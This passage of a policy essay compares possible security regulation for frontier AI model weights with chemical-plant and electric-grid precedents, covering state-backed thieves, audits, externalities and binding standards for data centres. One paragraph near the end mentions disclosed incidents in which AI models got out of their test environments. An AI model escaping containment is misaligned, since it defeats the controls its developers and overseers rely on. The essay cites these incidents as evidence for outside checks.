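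In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

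The suspicion is reasonable. The chemical and electricity industries both asked for laws when regulation already looked likely, and both got much of what they wanted. Anthropic could also afford evaluators more easily than a new competitor. But the power to block training would let officials interfere in how a company makes its product, which chemical makers always resisted. A compulsory wait would also hurt the leading developers most, including Anthropic. Sacks's charge would be stronger if the detailed rules suited Anthropic's models better than its rivals'.

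### A few companies instead of thousands of sites

A backlog like the one at CFATS would be less likely with frontier developers because there are so few of them. Khan counts roughly five, and Thomas expects an industry body to have perhaps a dozen members. A small team of inspectors could get to know each company well.

Responsible Care needed support from most of the chemical industry. For AI, von Knebel suggests concentrating on the few most influential developers and having an especially responsible one lead any voluntary effort, so that its practices spread. But because there are so few companies, each has more political influence than a typical chemical plant, and one that refuses to join leaves a large gap. Inspectors may also have to visit many data centres, some of which belong to other companies.

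### Attackers who work for governments

The chemical rules mainly aimed to stop terrorists, while the most capable thieves of AI models may work for foreign intelligence services. A law can make developers spend more on security, but it cannot guarantee that they will keep those services out.

One of RAND's sample standards would require developers to stop sophisticated state attackers from copying or altering weights. This is a performance standard like those in CFATS, but much harder to check. An inspector can judge whether a guard would notice someone cutting a fence, but has no comparable way to judge a network's defences against unknown hacking methods. RAND therefore suggests that government hackers attack the developers' systems as a test. Passing would be useful evidence, though a foreign intelligence service might have more time and better tools than the testers.

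### How quickly rules can change

Von Knebel quotes an admission that in the late 1990s the ACC "let Responsible Care go stale", along with advice to review such a programme every five to seven years. Reviews that far apart would be much too slow for AI. Binding rules can also be slow to change. The CFATS guidance, for example, went more than ten years without an update.

Performance standards should need updating less often. For technical details, AI regulators could copy a faster procedure from finance, where minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect immediately and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

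### Keeping weaknesses secret

A developer's security plan would be valuable to a thief, and the break-in at CISA in January 2024 showed the danger of storing many such plans in one online system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors could read some sensitive material at the company's offices under strict confidentiality agreements. Small chemical makers asked for a similar arrangement in 2005. Reviewing plans this way would be easier with a dozen AI companies than with 3,000 chemical sites.

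RAND's federal option would let the regulator name companies that broke the rules, whereas NERC keeps them anonymous. An AI regulator could name a company once it had fixed the weakness, which would keep some of the public pressure without helping attackers.

### Harm to outsiders

A developer has a strong commercial reason to protect its weights, since a rival could use a stolen copy to catch up. But the developer will not take into account all the harm a stolen model could do to other people.

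Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that $1 billion of extra security would reduce the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. The developer would save an expected $500 million, less than the security costs, so it would not buy the protection. The expected saving for everyone, including the developer, would be $2.5 billion.

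Developers also depend on one another's security, though less directly than grid companies do. If several have models of similar ability, a thief can target the developer with the weakest security, so better security at the others would do little to protect the public.

Losses to outsiders are much harder to estimate for frontier AI than for chemicals. Engineers can calculate how far a chlorine cloud might spread, but RAND notes that there is little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing widespread harm.

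### What only the government can supply

AI developers cannot search classified files on job applicants or find out for themselves what foreign intelligence services are planning. The RAND study suggests that the government share intelligence with them, help vet their staff and offer them the free hacking tests it already gives defence contractors. According to Thomas, developers also need an exception to antitrust law before they can safely agree on common rules with their competitors.

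The government could offer much of this without regulating security. When Congress let CFATS expire, chemical companies lost their terrorist watchlist checks along with the inspections. Separate legal authority for vetting AI workers could keep those checks in place even if security rules lapsed. But Khan warns that the security clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to use classified information in model testing do not yet exist in usable form.

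### Whether a disaster has to come first

Waiting for a disaster to prompt mandatory rules is a worse plan for AI than it was for the grid. The 2003 blackout was impossible to miss, but the theft of a model may leave no visible trace. The developer would still have its own copy, and a foreign government that stole the model would have good reason to keep quiet. The public might learn of the theft only after someone used the model in an attack, or never.

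The chemical law is a more encouraging precedent. Congress passed it before any terrorist attack on an American chemical plant, although the attacks of September 2001 had made one easy to imagine. AI developers have already disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and Cato cites these to argue that the risks are real. The incidents were failures of containment rather than of protection against theft, but they may still persuade politicians that companies' internal controls need outside checks.

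### The case for staying voluntary

Developers have money, expertise and a commercial reason to keep their model weights secret, while a regulator would start without settled standards. A bad early rule could make engineers spend time on paperwork or keep outdated defences. It could also slow American companies while competitors in China faced no similar requirement. Small developers might suffer most because they have fewer security staff.

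CFATS was slow to start, and nobody measured how much safer it made the sites, while the grid's voluntary cybersecurity standard took only seven months. This also suggests that policymakers could start with government intelligence and hacking tests, then write binding rules once they know which measures work.

Supporters of Responsible Care also told researchers that its gradual approach helped it succeed, because strict rules at the start might have put companies off. Von Knebel is hopeful that AI standards could likewise start weak and improve, but warns that weak standards may give a false sense of security. One study von Knebel cites found that regulators inspected Responsible Care members less often, and possibly more leniently, than other companies. A voluntary code can therefore weaken government checks before anyone has shown that it can replace them.

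The case for voluntary rules is weakest on verification. Companies in health care and defence overstated their own security, and AI developers can change their promises. Outside audits could address part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend audits that cover theft of models as well as misuse, and describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the top two are not yet feasible. Developers could also sign contracts with fixed fines, as western utilities did from 1999. But the company with the weakest security would have the least reason to sign, even though it would be the most attractive target for thieves.

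### Binding grid rules for AI data centres

AI companies may soon have to follow binding NERC standards for a different reason. Their data centres use so much electricity that a sudden change in demand can destabilise the grid. *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks* (Behr, 2026) describes how, after a transmission fault in Virginia in 2024, dozens of data centres switched to backup power to protect their equipment. The grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, which left generators producing more than customers were using. The grid kept running, but NERC warned that a larger loss could start a cascading failure.

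Training an AI model can also make a data centre's demand fall by 300 megawatts in moments and then rise again just as quickly. NERC found that data centre operators often did not warn grid operators about these swings or share the technical details engineers needed. It issued an alert in September 2025. By March 2026, NERC was saying in a paper that voluntary cooperation was possible but that "directly enforceable NERC standards may be needed instead".

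Utilities wanted data centres to follow rules similar to their own. The Data Center Coalition, which represents large technology companies, would not say whether it supported binding standards. It said cooperation since the earlier incidents had already prevented new ones. The chip maker NVIDIA said its newer systems smoothed out the swings in demand.

On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). Six days later, data centres in Northern Virginia dropped 3,800 megawatts of demand, about two and a half times as much as in 2024. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland 2026) reports that it was the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. PJM began considering rules that would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances.

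NERC's standards had passed their final industry vote by 15 October. They would apply to computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM each sent FERC a proposal (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

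NERC went from an alert to proposed binding standards in about 14 months, partly because Section 215 already gave it and FERC the power to regulate users of the grid. No American regulator has comparable authority over the security of AI models. The new standards would protect the grid from data centres, but they would not stop hackers from stealing the weights of models stored there.
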